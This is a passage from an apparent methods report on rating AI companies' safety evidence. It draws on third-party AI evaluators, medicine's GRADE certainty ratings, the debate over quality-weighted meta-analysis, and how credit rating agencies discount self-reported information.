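Evaluators can also make the scope of their work clearer. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators verify or falsify specific safety claims by developers. A rater could then match each finding to an indicator, and would be less tempted to treat a narrow result as a general endorsement.

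### Why imperfect audits still help

Weak audits still provide some evidence. Under Gujarat's old system, a pass raised the probability of compliance by 10 percentage points. A fail was probably much stronger evidence, since auditors had little reason to fail a paying client falsely. Raters can likewise trust an unwelcome finding more than a clean result from the same evaluator. An example of an unwelcome finding is METR's view that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed a warning threshold.

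Outsiders with access can also show how a company's public statements differ from what it says in private. In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version of Anthropic's report, which METR had read. The central estimate in that version was just below 2. Anthropic considered a figure above 2 plausible, although it thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low.

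METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement was defensible, but readers could easily have concluded that the speed-up was much smaller. Without an outsider who had seen both versions, nobody could have corrected that impression.

Audits may also deter misreporting. Duflo and colleagues found tentative evidence that auditors working under the old system became more accurate after one of their clients had a surprise repeat measurement. An earlier review by METR (2026) covered the automated-research section of Anthropic's February risk report, and METR expected Anthropic to change the public version in line with its updated review. A company that expects outsiders to compare its public claims with its private records has a good reason to write more carefully.

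But deterrence depends on consequences. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. Gyges also cites METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. The comparison is too generous for now, because AI companies can ask evaluators to leave, which banks can't do with their supervisors.

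Still, METR's unwelcome findings are evidence against the view that its work is only for show. Publishing them can damage a company's reputation even if METR can't impose a fine. The objection about METR's authority is stronger, because Anthropic might cooperate less if a finding threatened an important launch.

Imperfect audits do the most harm when people give them full weight. A rater who trusted every pass under Gujarat's old audit system would have reported that about 85% of readings were within the limit, but repeat measurements showed that 56% were.

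### What separates strong from weak verification

The Gujarat reforms suggest that a rater should look first at who chooses and pays the evaluator. METR and Transluce did better than Gujarat's old auditors by refusing payment, but they still depend on the companies for access. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to embed evaluators. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic concedes pooled or government funding would be better. A pool would work best if the companies also gave up the choice of evaluator, because Duflo and colleagues warn that plants could otherwise keep shopping for favourable auditors.

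Another sign of reliability is whether anyone checks the evaluator. In Gujarat, auditors knew that a second team might repeat any of their readings. For AI companies, a second evaluator could repeat a random share of the first one's tests and read the unredacted evidence. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, argues in EconoTimes that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. A skilled team of six with a repeatable method may be more reliable than a team of sixty that only holds interviews.

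The AI Assurance Levels mostly describe an audit's length and depth of access, so a rater should record independence and publication rights separately. On the source ladder, METR's work at Anthropic and Transluce's at OpenAI would both get a 3, because the companies can limit what the evaluators see or publish. But METR's work is stronger, because METR can say when redacted evidence was important to a conclusion about Anthropic, while Transluce can't publish anything it learns about OpenAI's internal-only models. A rater should therefore give Transluce's report little weight on any indicator about how OpenAI uses AI internally, even if the report is good on released models.

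Verified evidence deserves close to full weight when the evaluators examined the exact thing an indicator describes, were free to publish a bad result, and recorded enough for someone else to check their work. When the company controls one of these conditions, the finding is usually still better evidence than the company's own word, but the rater should discount it as well.

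## How GRADE rates evidence, and the case against quality scores

Reviewers who use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), medicine's main system for rating evidence, estimate how well a treatment works and then separately rate their certainty as high, moderate, low or very low. The certainty rating does not change the estimate. The alternative is to give each study a numerical quality score and give more weight to studies with higher scores. Many researchers turned against this approach, partly because the result could depend on which scoring scale a reviewer picked, but some statisticians still defend it.

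Cochrane, an international organisation that publishes reviews of medical research, has adopted GRADE. By 2025 the instructions for using it were scattered across many papers published over 20 years. *Why Core GRADE is needed* (Guyatt, Hultcrantz and colleagues, 2025) describes this guidance as out of date and poorly organised. It proposes a simpler replacement, Core GRADE, which the *BMJ* published in seven parts.

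### Certainty needs a target

A GRADE rating applies to a specific claim. *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) defines certainty as confidence that the true effect lies on one side of a threshold or within a range. The threshold can be zero, if the question is whether a treatment has any effect, or the smallest difference that patients would care about.

Their example is a review of corticosteroids for pneumonia. The drugs prevented an estimated 29 deaths per 1,000 patients, with a 95% confidence interval (the range in which the true effect plausibly lies) of 6 to 52. If the question is whether corticosteroids save any lives, the whole interval is above zero, so reviewers have no reason to lower their certainty. If they use the same data to ask whether the drugs save at least 10 lives per 1,000, part of the interval is below 10, so they lower the rating.

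The same applies to a safety score. A rater can't sensibly be "fairly certain" of a 7 out of 10 without saying how far off the score would have to be to count as wrong. It is much easier to be certain that the true score is at least 5 than that it is between 6.5 and 7.5.

### Starting levels and reasons to lower them

Randomised trials start at high certainty because chance decides who gets the treatment, which tends to make the groups alike. Other studies start at low, because people who get a treatment may differ from those who don't in ways that researchers can't fully adjust for. Reviewers then look for five problems:

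| Reason to lower certainty | The problem |
|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Flaws in a study's design or conduct could push its result in one direction |
| Inconsistency | The studies disagree, and reviewers can't explain why |
| Indirectness | The studies cover different patients, treatments or outcomes from those in question |
| Imprecision | The data are too thin to show which side of the threshold the effect is on |
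| Publication bias | Researchers or sponsors have probably left unfavourable results unpublished |

Each problem can lower the rating by one level, and a severe one can lower it by more. For example, reviewers usually take off two levels for imprecision if the confidence interval for a treatment's effect includes both an important benefit and an important harm.

*Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains how to handle risk of bias when some studies are sound and others aren't. Reviewers first label each study as low or high risk. If high-risk studies carry most of the weight in the average (the suggested cutoff is 55% or 65%), reviewers keep all the studies and usually lower the certainty rating. If there is a fair amount of low-risk evidence, they compare the two groups' results. If the results agree, the flaws probably had little effect, so reviewers use all the studies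 and don't lower the rating. If the results clearly disagree, they use only the low-risk studies.

The pneumonia reviewers also looked at how long patients stayed in hospital. Corticosteroids shortened the stay by an average of 1.0 day in three trials with a low risk of bias and 4.4 days in six trials with a high risk. The reviewers reported the 1.0-day figure and did not lower their certainty. So reviewers using GRADE do sometimes change the estimate, but they do it by leaving out evidence that better evidence contradicts, not by applying a percentage discount.

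Reviewers should also consider the direction of a bias. In trials of the malaria drug primaquine, doctors knew who had received it, which would tend to make them blame the drug for more side effects. The trials still found no increase in side effects, so the flaw strengthened that conclusion, and the reviewers didn't lower the rating.

Publication bias can be very large. Guyatt and colleagues cite a comparison of the published results of 74 antidepressant trials with the US Food and Drug Administration's reading of them. The agency considered 38 trials positive, and 37 of these were published. Of the other 36, 22 were never published and 11 were published as if they were positive. A doctor who read all 51 published trials would have seen 48 apparent successes, or 94%, when the true share across all 74 was 51%. Selective publication can badly distort the overall picture even if every published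 number is accurate, although in this case some results were also misdescribed.

Reviewers usually can't see the missing studies, so they infer them from suspicious gaps in the results, such as a lack of small studies with unfavourable findings. Guyatt and colleagues also suggest lowering the certainty when all the studies are small and industry sponsors ran most of them. Reviewers can rarely measure publication bias, so they record it only as "undetected" or "strongly suspected".

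### When certainty can rise

Evidence from non-randomised studies can move up from low if the effect is very large and the studies have no other serious problems. A relative risk above 2 or below 0.5 can add one level, and one above 5 or below 0.2 can add two. A relative risk of 2 means that an outcome is twice as common in one group as in the other. Large effects can raise the rating because hidden differences between the groups are unlikely to double a risk and very unlikely to multiply it by five. For example, studies found that the odds of sudden infant death were about 4.5 times as high for babies who slept on their fronts, which justifies moving the evidence up one level even though nobody had run a randomised trial.

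A steady relationship between dose and effect can also raise certainty, but it can mislead. Several studies found more pancreatic cancer among people who drank more coffee. Smoking turned out to explain the pattern, because heavier smokers also drank more coffee.

The starting level can also depend on the claim. A study of more than 97,000 people who had a colonoscopy counted serious bleeding and bowel perforations in the following 30 days. It had no comparison group, which would normally make it very weak evidence. But these injuries almost never happen to people who haven't had the procedure, so Guyatt and colleagues consider the study as trustworthy on this point as a rigorous trial. Some AI evidence doesn't need a comparison group either. For example, an outside tester who gets a model to produce working attack code has shown that the model can produce it.

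### The estimate and the certainty side by side

GRADE users present their results in a table with a row for each important outcome. Each row gives the size of the effect, the certainty of the evidence, and the reasons for raising or lowering that certainty, according to HIFA's *BMJ* (2025), a health network's digest of the last two Core GRADE papers. A reader who disagrees with one judgement can change it without redoing the rest.

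Multiplying the effect by the certainty would hide all this. Suppose a reviewer decided that "moderate" was worth 0.75 and reported that corticosteroids prevent about 22 deaths per 1,000 instead of 29. No data support 22, and a reader couldn't distinguish it from a well-established finding of 22, which might call for a different decision. The problem is worse with harms, since poor research on a drug's dangers would make the drug look safer. If weak studies suggest that a drug causes 40 strokes per 1,000 patients, and a reviewer multiplies by 0.25 because the evidence is poor, the table will show 10.

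High or moderate certainty typically supports a strong recommendation, while low or very low certainty leads to a conditional one, which gives doctors more room to consider a patient's circumstances and preferences. When reviewers need one certainty rating for several outcomes, they usually take the lowest rating among the outcomes critical to the decision rather than an average, according to BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?*, so excellent evidence that a drug relieves pain can't make up for poor evidence on whether it causes heart attacks.

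### Twenty-five quality scales, seventeen trials

To produce a quality score, a reviewer gives a study points for good practices, such as hiding from patients which treatment they got, and adds them up. People disagree about which practices deserve points, though the scores look more precise than GRADE's four labels. Slides in the University of Bristol's *Investigating and dealing with bias* cite a 1995 survey of 25 checklists, which had from 3 to 34 items and many of which never defined quality. The slides also quote the epidemiologist Sander Greenland, who in 1994 called quality scoring "perhaps the most insidious form of subjectivity masquerading as objectivity".

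In 1999, Jüni and colleagues tested how much the choice of scale matters. They took 17 trials that compared two kinds of heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots after surgery, and used 25 different scales to divide the trials into high and low quality. Then they calculated the average result for each group.

The same trials gave different answers depending on the scale used to rate them. In the trials rated high-quality, the relative risk of a clot with the newer heparin ranged from 0.63, a 37% reduction, to 0.90, a 10% reduction that could easily have been chance. With 6 of the scales, the high-quality trials showed almost no advantage for the newer drug, while the low-quality ones showed a clear benefit. With 7 others the pattern was reversed, and with the remaining 12 the two groups gave similar results. A reviewer could therefore have chosen a scale to show that the newer drug's benefit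 came only from bad research, or to show the opposite.

The total scores also had no significant association with the trials' results, but one individual item did. Trials exaggerated the benefit by 35% on average when the people checking for clots knew which drug a patient had received, although the uncertainty was wide (1% to 57%). A total score combines an item like this with others that may make no difference in the trials being assessed. *Assessing the quality of controlled clinical trials* therefore recommends looking separately at the effect of each key item, including the generation and concealment of the random allocation, blinding, and the handling of patients who drop out.

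A rater who scores AI evidence by adding up points for access, independence and freshness runs the same risk. Points for six weeks of access might offset the points lost to a company's veto over the findings, even though the access doesn't make up for the veto.

### Why a quality weight leaves some bias behind

Some weighting schemes avoid long checklists. Villner and Bottai (2025), in *A Review of Methods for Research Synthesis*, describe one by Spiegelhalter and Best, who gave randomised trials a weight of 1, studies based on patient registries 0.5, and case series (reports on a group of treated patients) 0.2. The weights come from the formula

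$$q_j = \frac{\sigma_E^2}{\sigma_E^2 + \sigma_{Ij}^2}$$

where $\sigma_{Ij}^2$ is how much a study's own flaws could make its result vary, and $\sigma_E^2$ is the variation that comes from studying different people or circumstances. A weight of 0.2 therefore implies that a case series' flaws add four times as much variation as those outside differences do. The formula assumes that reviewers have already corrected for any average bias, or that there is none.

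Greenland and O'Rourke (2001) explain what goes wrong without that correction. They argue that quality has many dimensions, which matter differently in different applications and are hard to measure from published papers. But even if one number could capture quality, they say, using it as a weight would produce a biased estimate. If each study $j$ has an ordinary weight $w_j$, a quality score $q_j$ and a bias $b_j$, the bias in the average is

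$$\frac{\sum_j q_j w_j b_j}{\sum_j q_j w_j}$$

The bias in a quality-weighted average reaches zero only if every biased study gets a score of zero or the biases happen to cancel out. Halving a flawed study's weight reduces its influence on the average but doesn't make its result any less biased. Greenland and O'Rourke accept that weighting could be worthwhile if it reduced random error enough to make up for the bias.

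For example, suppose reviewers have two trials of a drug. The smaller one is sound, and its estimate of lives saved per 1,000 patients has a typical random error of 4. The larger one has a typical random error of only 2, but a design flaw makes its estimate too high. An ordinary meta-analysis (a statistical average of several studies) weights each trial by one over its squared error, so the flawed trial gets 80% of the weight. The table shows the typical total error in the average for different quality scores, if the flaw adds 6 lives to the estimate or only 1:

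| Quality score of the flawed trial | Its share of the weight | Typical error if it runs 6 too high | Typical error if it runs 1 too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no discount) | 80% | 5.1 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 4.4 | 2.0 |
| 0.1 | 29% | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| 0 (left out) | 0% | 4.0 | 4.0 |

If the flaw adds 6 lives, a score of 0.1 works best, better than leaving the trial out. If the flaw adds only 1, the same score makes the typical error about 50% larger than it would be with no discount. The right score depends on the size of the bias, but a checklist records only that the flaw exists.

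Greenland and O'Rourke preferred to model how results change with each aspect of quality. Zhang, Konstantinidis and colleagues (2023) offer a practical version, based on an idea of the statistician Donald Rubin, one of the paper's authors. They estimate how studies' results vary with the quality of their design, then use that relationship to predict what an ideal study would have found. This goes after the bias directly. For AI scorecards it would need the paired self-reports and outside checks that nobody has collected yet. (Weights can also come from measured error instead of a checklist, which avoids part of the problem.)

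### The quality-effects model and its critics

Doi and Thalib defended quality weighting with a new method in *A quality-effects model for meta-analysis* (2008). The usual way to combine studies that disagree is a random-effects model, which estimates how much the studies' true results vary and adds that variation to every study's error. This makes the weights more equal, so small studies gain influence regardless of their quality. Doi and Thalib thought the adjustment should instead depend on differences in the studies' methods.

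*Advances in the meta-analysis of heterogeneous clinical trials II* (Doi, Barendregt and colleagues, 2015) describes an updated version. A reviewer scores each study on a quality scale and divides each score by the highest in the set, so the best study gets a 1. The reviewer then multiplies each study's ordinary weight by this relative score. The method redistributes the removed weight among the studies in proportion to their quality, and widens the confidence interval to allow for disagreement between them.

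In about a million simulated meta-analyses, the quality-effects model had smaller errors than the random-effects model when studies disagreed. When Doi and colleagues replaced the quality scores with random numbers, the quality-effects model's errors were the same size as the random-effects model's. They see this as reassuring, since a reviewer with useless scores would do no worse than one using the standard method. But the confidence intervals became less reliable, containing the true value about 90% of the time instead of the intended 95%.

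They also applied it to 19 trials of magnesium after heart attacks, a case well known because the average of the trials conflicted with one very large trial. The random-effects model gave an odds ratio for death of 0.71, with an interval from 0.57 to 0.89, which looks like clear evidence that magnesium saves lives. The quality-effects model gave 0.81, with an interval from 0.61 to 1.08, so magnesium might make no difference. The second result is more cautious and seems more sensible, but the example can't prove that the method is right.

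In reply to the bias argument, Doi says that earlier critics judged quality scores by how well they track the size and direction of bias, but his method doesn't need scores to do this. It treats bias as extra variation, some of it upward and some downward, and uses the score only to decide how much weight to move away from a study.

That is a fair defence if studies err in different directions. The simulations used a similar assumption, and their quality scores were derived from the same bias that was added to the studies, with some noise. So they show that the method works when the scores are informative and does limited damage when the scores are random. They don't show that real checklists are informative, and the heparin trials cast doubt on that.

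Stone, Gurunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Stratification by quality-induced selection bias in a meta-analysis of clinical trials*, re-examined the 25 scales and attributed the results to splitting the trials into groups by quality. Low-quality trials tend to be small or to report large effects. A big trial in the low-quality group is therefore more likely to have reported a large effect, and its size gives it a lot of weight in the group's average. This creates a link between size and effect that doesn't exist among the trials as a whole. When Stone and colleagues kept all the trials together, they got consistent results with every scale. Doi co-wrote the paper, so it isn't an independent test of his approach, but the explanation can be judged on its own merits.

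Mao (2026), in *Adjusting meta-analyses for study quality*, disagrees with Stone and colleagues about splitting, and finds that splitting can give more consistent results with random-effects models. Mao also defends weighting, on the grounds that a reviewer who refuses to use quality scores still uses weights that implicitly treat every study as equally good. In Mao's simulations, quality weighting reduced bias when the scale's reliability was above 0.5. This is compatible with Greenland and O'Rourke's argument, because weighting can reduce bias and still leave a large error. In the two-trial example, a quality score of 0.5 reduces the average's bias from 4.8 lives to 4.0.

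Hait (2026), in *Design-Indexed Heterogeneity in Meta-Analysis*, points out that multiplying weights by a quality score doesn't identify any bias, and proposes testing whether better-designed studies vary less before giving them more weight. In an example with 18 studies, the better-designed ones didn't vary less, and the method fell back to the ordinary random-effects result. In simulations with a realistic link between design and variation, the gain in accuracy was negligible. The largest gain, under deliberately extreme conditions, was about 10%.

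The dispute continues, and researchers still use the method. JBI's *Quality effects meta-analysis in Stata*, which introduces a tutorial on the quality-effects model, says medical papers increasingly cite the model.

For AI scorecards, the critics have the better case. If self-reports mostly err in a company's favour, it is wrong to treat their bias as variation in both directions. The method also grades studies relative to the best one available, so if company A's four self-reports were equally poor, each would get a relative score of 1 and A's score would stay at 7.0.

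### How well raters agree

GRADE avoids a misleading numerical score, but it still relies on reviewers' judgements, which don't always agree. Guyatt and colleagues report that studies have found low agreement between reviewers who use RoB 2, Cochrane's tool for judging risk of bias in randomised trials. Review teams often misapply the first version of ROBINS-I, a similar tool for non-randomised studies, because its questions are demanding and easy to misunderstand. Core GRADE recommends simpler tools, but simplicity alone may not produce agreement, and reviewers have little experience so far with ROBUST-RCT, the new tool for trials.

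Reviewers disagree partly because they use different thresholds for high risk of bias. Guyatt and colleagues describe three reviews that required one, two and three serious flaws, respectively, to label a study high risk. A study with two flaws would be high risk in the first two reviews and low risk in the third. Guyatt and colleagues consider a threshold of one or two reasonable and three questionable, but they doubt that anyone will ever find the correct one, because nobody knows how often a risk of bias leads to actual bias.

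Small disagreements can also add up. If two raters agree 85% of the time on each of the five reasons for lowering certainty, and their disagreements are independent, they will agree on all five only 44% of the time. They will give the same final rating more often than that, since both can reach "low" even if one takes off a level for imprecision and the other for inconsistency. Agreement on the final rating therefore overstates how often raters agree about what is wrong with the evidence.

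Requiring written reasons helps here. It doesn't make raters agree, but it shows where they differ.

### The main criticisms of GRADE

The cutoffs are partly arbitrary. If high-risk studies carry 60% of the weight, one team can lower the rating and another can leave it unchanged, and both will have followed the guidance. Guyatt and colleagues acknowledge such close calls, but a reader who sees only "moderate" won't know that the rating was almost "high".

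The label also doesn't indicate the size or direction of a likely error. "Low certainty" can describe an estimate that is almost certainly too high as well as one that is equally likely to be too high or too low. Reviewers may explain the difference in a footnote, but people who skip footnotes will miss it. This is a serious weakness when applying GRADE to self-reports, where the direction of the error is one of the few things a rater can guess.

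Stone and colleagues' argument about splitting also applies to Core GRADE. Reviewers who drop the high-risk studies when they disagree with the low-risk ones are selecting by quality, which could distort the remaining average. In the pneumonia review, keeping them would have meant averaging 1.0 day with 4.4 days, which is hard to defend if flaws produced the larger figure. Mao's point about hidden weights applies too, because reviewers who keep all the studies and lower the certainty still let the flawed ones count fully towards the estimate.

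Quality scores are still not a better choice, because their arbitrary points change the estimate itself. This is much harder for a reader to undo than an arbitrary cutoff in GRADE, which changes a label that comes with reasons.

### Rating OpenAI's external testing

Pre-deployment external testing is a good indicator for trying out the GRADE steps, because the evidence is detailed but mostly comes from the company. The claim is that outsiders had enough access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before release to have a good chance of finding serious problems. As an invented example, suppose a rater gives OpenAI a 7 out of 10, thinks the true score could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 8, and considers 6 the minimum for adequate testing. The rater then assesses how certain they are that the true score is at least 6.

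GRADE has no starting level for company documents. The closest equivalent is to start outside checks at high and self-reports at low.

| Step | Judgement | Certainty so far |
|---|---|---|
| Starting level | The details come from OpenAI's system card and survey answers | Low |
| Risk of bias | No further reduction, because the low start already allows for OpenAI's interest in a good score | Low |
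| Inconsistency | Impossible to judge, because both documents come from OpenAI | Low |
| Indirectness | No reduction, because the evidence is about GPT-5.5 itself | Low |
| Imprecision | The plausible range, 5 to 8, crosses the threshold of 6 | Very low |
| Publication bias | Strongly suspected, because testers need OpenAI's approval to publish results from before release | Very low |
| Reasons to raise certainty | None | Very low |

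The result is "7 out of 10, very low certainty", with the reasons beside it. Very low certainty doesn't mean that the testing was poor. If a rater multiplied 7 by, say, 0.25 and published a score of 1.75, readers would conclude that OpenAI barely lets outsiders test its models. The evidence doesn't support that conclusion, since OpenAI described up to three weeks of access to versions without refusal training or filters.

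Some of these steps would change for a different claim. Suppose the indicator measured whether outsiders tested the model before anyone, including OpenAI's own staff, used it widely. OpenAI's admission that testing finished only after broad internal use would then count against the company. The rater would give a low score with more certainty, because any bias in OpenAI's account would probably make the score too high.

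Better evidence would also change the rating. If the testers could publish whatever they liked and had described their access in detail, the claim's rating would start at high. If the plausible range still ran from 5 to 8, imprecision would lower the rating to moderate. The score could stay at 7, but a reader would have much better grounds for believing it.

### One source instead of many studies

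GRADE rates a body of studies that estimate the same effect, while a scorecard often has only one source for each indicator. This makes two of GRADE's five reasons for lowering certainty much less useful. Raters can't find inconsistency in a single system card, so an indicator with one source will look more consistent than an indicator with three sources that disagree, even though the three provide more information. Raters also can't check for publication bias by looking for gaps in the pattern of results, because the statistical tests for it need at least ten studies.

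Medical reviewers sometimes have to rate a single study. Clarity Research's *Core GRADE*, a page of questions and answers, advises that they can still suspect that other studies went unpublished, and that they can lower the rating by up to three levels if the study recorded very few events. But even a single trial has patients to count, and its confidence interval is calculated from its data. OpenAI's account of its testing gives no sample size. The range from 5 to 8 in the example is only the rater's opinion, and a more confident rater could have avoided the reduction for imprecision by writing 6 to 8.

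The starting levels also have weaker support. Researchers have compared many randomised trials with other kinds of study, and GRADE's thresholds for large effects come from models of how much hidden differences could distort a result. Nobody has done the same for AI companies' statements, so starting them at low is a reasonable convention, not a finding. It may also be too coarse, because most indicators for most companies would start at low and fall to very low after one reduction, and the label would no longer distinguish a detailed system card from a vague blog post. The source ladder's separate grades for specific and vague company statements preserve that distinction.

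A GRADE rating also covers one outcome at a time, so it doesn't show when several indicators share a source and are likely to be wrong together.

Medicine and AI safety rankings differ most in what happens after the evidence is rated. A doctor who reads "low certainty" can recommend a treatment conditionally, so the label changes the decision even though the estimate stays the same. A table that ranks AI companies by score has no such step unless the rater adds one.

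## How credit rating agencies handle unverified information

Credit rating agencies lower a rating when the evidence behind it is weak, whereas reviewers who use GRADE usually leave the estimate unchanged and label its certainty. A credit rating is an opinion about how likely a company, a government or a bond is to default, or fail to pay what it owes. When the evidence is weak, an agency can refuse to give a rating, cap it, or assume a higher chance of default. It can later compare these penalties with actual defaults. Even though agencies could make this comparison, they were too lenient towards self-reported income for years before the 2008 financial crisis.

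### What issuers supply and what agencies check

The process usually starts when an issuer, the organisation that sells the debt, asks for a rating. Fitch Ratings' *The Rating Process* (2023) describes the procedure at Fitch, one of the three largest agencies along with S&P and Moody's. The issuer provides private information such as management forecasts and risk reports, and its managers normally meet the analysts. Fitch seeks "reasonable verification" of the facts from independent sources, where they exist. It can't compel an issuer to disclose anything, and says it wouldn't seek the right to. Fitch can still use a figure that nobody outside the issuer can confirm, as long as it considers the source credible.

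Fitch won't assign a rating if it thinks the available information is insufficient, and it withdraws an existing rating if the information becomes insufficient. A committee, normally of five to nine voting members, has to agree on the rating and on whether the evidence is good enough to support it. When Fitch withdraws a rating, its policy is to publish the last rating and the reason for the withdrawal. It doesn't withdraw a rating just because the issuer asks, which makes it harder to escape a bad one. But an issuer might still escape by no longer cooperating, because Fitch accepts a lack of information as a reason to withdraw a rating.

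Agencies can't check every loan behind a mortgage bond. In a letter to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), Fitch Ratings (2010) said that agencies lack the resources and have to rely on independent third parties. It asked the SEC to make issuers hire these third parties, because it doubted that all issuers would otherwise pay for a meaningful review.

For large pools of loans, Fitch suggested checking a random sample big enough to estimate the error rate to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence. In a pool of $N$ loans, the most cautious version of this standard needs a sample of about

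$$n = \frac{384}{1 + 383/N}$$

That is 370 files in a pool of 10,000 loans. For the Future of Life Institute's index, it would be 34 of the 37 indicators for each company. Sampling saves a lot of work with mortgages but would save almost none here, so a rater of AI companies may as well try to check every indicator.

### Higher assumed risk for weakly documented loans

Rating agencies discount weak evidence most explicitly when they rate residential mortgage-backed securities, which are bonds that pay investors from the repayments on a pool of home loans. The agency estimates how many borrowers will default and how much each default will lose. A borrower's income affects both estimates, and lenders accept different kinds of evidence for it. Full documentation typically means tax returns or payslips. With a bank-statement loan, common among the self-employed, the lender works out the income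 from deposits.

In June 2022 Fitch rated bonds backed by 747 loans worth $390.8 million. Lenders had used alternatives to full documentation for about 87% of the pool (Krechevsky, 2022, *Fitch Assigns Ratings To A Non-QM Offering*). Fitch multiplied the bank-statement loans' probability of default by 1.5. If a fully documented loan had a 6% chance of default, an otherwise identical bank-statement loan would have a 9% chance. If a third of the loans in a pool got this penalty and the rest stayed at 6%, the average would rise to 7%.

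Fitch also allowed for larger losses per default, partly because some borrowers might argue in court that the lender hadn't properly checked whether they could repay. The two adjustments multiply, so if the chance of default is 1.5 times as high and the loss from each default is a third larger, the expected loss doubles. In 2015 Fitch had warned issuers that loans outside the US "qualified mortgage" standards would probably face a "double penalty" if they also had weak income documentation, as Inside Mortgage Finance's *Rating Services Take Dim View of Alt Doc Loans* (2015) reported.

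Issuers divide a mortgage deal into senior and junior bonds, and the junior bonds take the first losses. *MBS Ratings and the Mortgage Credit Boom* (Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Vickery, 2010) gives an example in which a $1 billion pool of mortgages supports $850 million of AAA bonds, so losses have to exceed 15% of the pool before they reach the AAA investors. If the rating agency expects more defaults, it can require a larger cushion against losses instead of lowering the rating on every bond. A documentation penalty therefore costs the issuer money, because less of the deal gets the top rating, and this gives lenders a reason to collect better evidence.

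### Reviews of the loan files

Agencies also use reports from outside firms that inspect the loan files. These firms check the credit decision, legal compliance, the property's valuation and the accuracy of the data, and list every case where the lender broke its own guidelines. Fitch adjusts its modelled losses based on their findings, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Fitch Assumes Higher Probability Of Loss With Non-QM Loans* (2023). In its *Presale* (2025) for an A&D Mortgage deal, S&P Global Ratings lists the results of a review of every loan among the factors behind its preliminary ratings.

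A clean file review doesn't remove the need for a documentation penalty. The reviewer can confirm that the lender collected 12 months of bank statements and added up the deposits correctly, but that doesn't prove the deposits were income or that they will continue.

The reviewers vary in quality. Fitch expects them to have no ties to the lender, the issuer or the bank selling the bonds. In 2018 it replaced its simpler classification of review firms with a tiered one, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *Fitch Ratings Offers More Detailed Grading of MBS Due Diligence Firms* (2018). AI raters could grade evaluators in tiers too, although they have far fewer to compare.

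### Checking the size of the penalty

Because mortgages have clear outcomes, anyone with the data can check whether a multiplier of 1.5 is reasonable. The rating agency KBRA found that loans with alternative documentation defaulted at rates 12.9% higher, on average, than fully documented ones, which is a multiplier of about 1.13.

This doesn't prove that Fitch's penalty was too harsh. Fitch compared loans that were otherwise alike, while KBRA averaged over different borrowers, and lenders may ask for a larger deposit or a better credit score when the income evidence is weak. KBRA says default rates differ less than one might expect largely because lenders try to avoid combining several risks in one loan. Fitch's figure also applied only to bank-statement loans, and a rating has to hold up in a recession worse than the years in KBRA's data.

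Recent figures are also inconclusive. *Non-QM risk builds in Southeast, self-employed loans* (Finkelstein, 2026) reported in October 2026 that impairments on alternative-documentation loans had risen by more than 2 percentage points since 2025, while fully documented loans and loans judged on rental income had improved. A few days earlier, *Non-QM delinquencies stabilizing across recent vintages* (Kingsley, 2026) had reported Fitch's finding that bank-statement loans were improving relative to rental-income loans. The two reports may cover different loans or define a troubled loan differently. Still, if analysts with this much data can reach such different results, a rater with nine AI companies should expect to revise any penalty often.

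Agencies sometimes drop a penalty when the evidence changes, such as when years of payments become more informative than a borrower's original paperwork. In 2017, Fitch stopped considering the original documentation of certain pre-2009 mortgages whose borrowers had fallen behind and then resumed paying. It now treats these loans as fully documented because borrowers with good and bad paperwork had started to behave alike, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *Fitch Revises Loss Model for Rating MBS Backed By RPLs and NPLs* (2017).

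Moody's applied similar reasoning to older loans whose lenders had collapsed and could no longer supply records. HousingWire reported that Moody's asked for at least 12 months of payment history before a loan could qualify for an investment-grade rating (BBB- or higher on S&P's scale), and said that a loan with less would most likely get no rating. This policy combines a cap on the rating with a refusal to rate, and an issuer can avoid both by supplying the payment history.

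### How S&P uses other agencies' ratings

S&P sometimes assesses pools of assets that include bonds it has not rated. Until July 2024, it generally adjusted other agencies' ratings before using them, and it based these adjustments partly on statistical comparisons. It then replaced the adjustments with limits on how much outside ratings can influence its own (S&P Global Ratings, 2024).

| How much S&P's rating depends on the assets | Use of other agencies' ratings |
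|---|---|
| They are the sole or a substantial driver | None |
| They are a primary driver, in a diversified pool | Usually for less than half of the pool, and only from agencies whose ratings S&P has found comparable |
| They are one of several secondary factors | A wider range of agencies |

If several agencies have rated the same bond, S&P typically uses the lowest rating, which it converts to its own scale and then takes at face value.

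S&P decides whether another agency's ratings are comparable to its own by checking how often the bonds that agency rated have defaulted, and how the agency rated bonds that S&P also rated. AI raters could use the second test now, since several scorecards cover the same companies. This test would show which rater is more generous, but not which one is right.

Some error gets past the limits. If another agency's ratings are two notches too high (a notch is one step on the scale, such as from A to A-) and cover 40% of a pool, the average input is 0.8 notches too high. S&P accepts this error for moderately important evidence and does its own analysis when more is at stake. The old adjustments had also been lowering some ratings. S&P expected the change to raise up to 10% of its credit ratings of fixed-income funds by one notch and leave its other ratings unchanged.

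For AI safety, the sensible part of this policy is demanding better evidence for the indicators that most affect a grade. If outside testing carries 30% of the weight, a rater should work harder to verify it than to verify an indicator that carries 2%.

### What US rules make agencies disclose

SEC Rule 17g-7 requires registered rating agencies to publish a standard form with each rating, with some exceptions for securities sold only outside the US. Under eCFR's *§ 240.17g-7 Disclosure requirements*, agencies must describe the data and its effect on the rating, but the rule doesn't specify how much to deduct for poor data.

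An agency must say how reliable its data were, whether its historical data were limited, and whether it lacked documents that would have better informed the rating. It must say whether it used outside reviewers and what they found. It must also say whether the issuer paid for the rating, and whether the same client bought other services from the agency in the past year.

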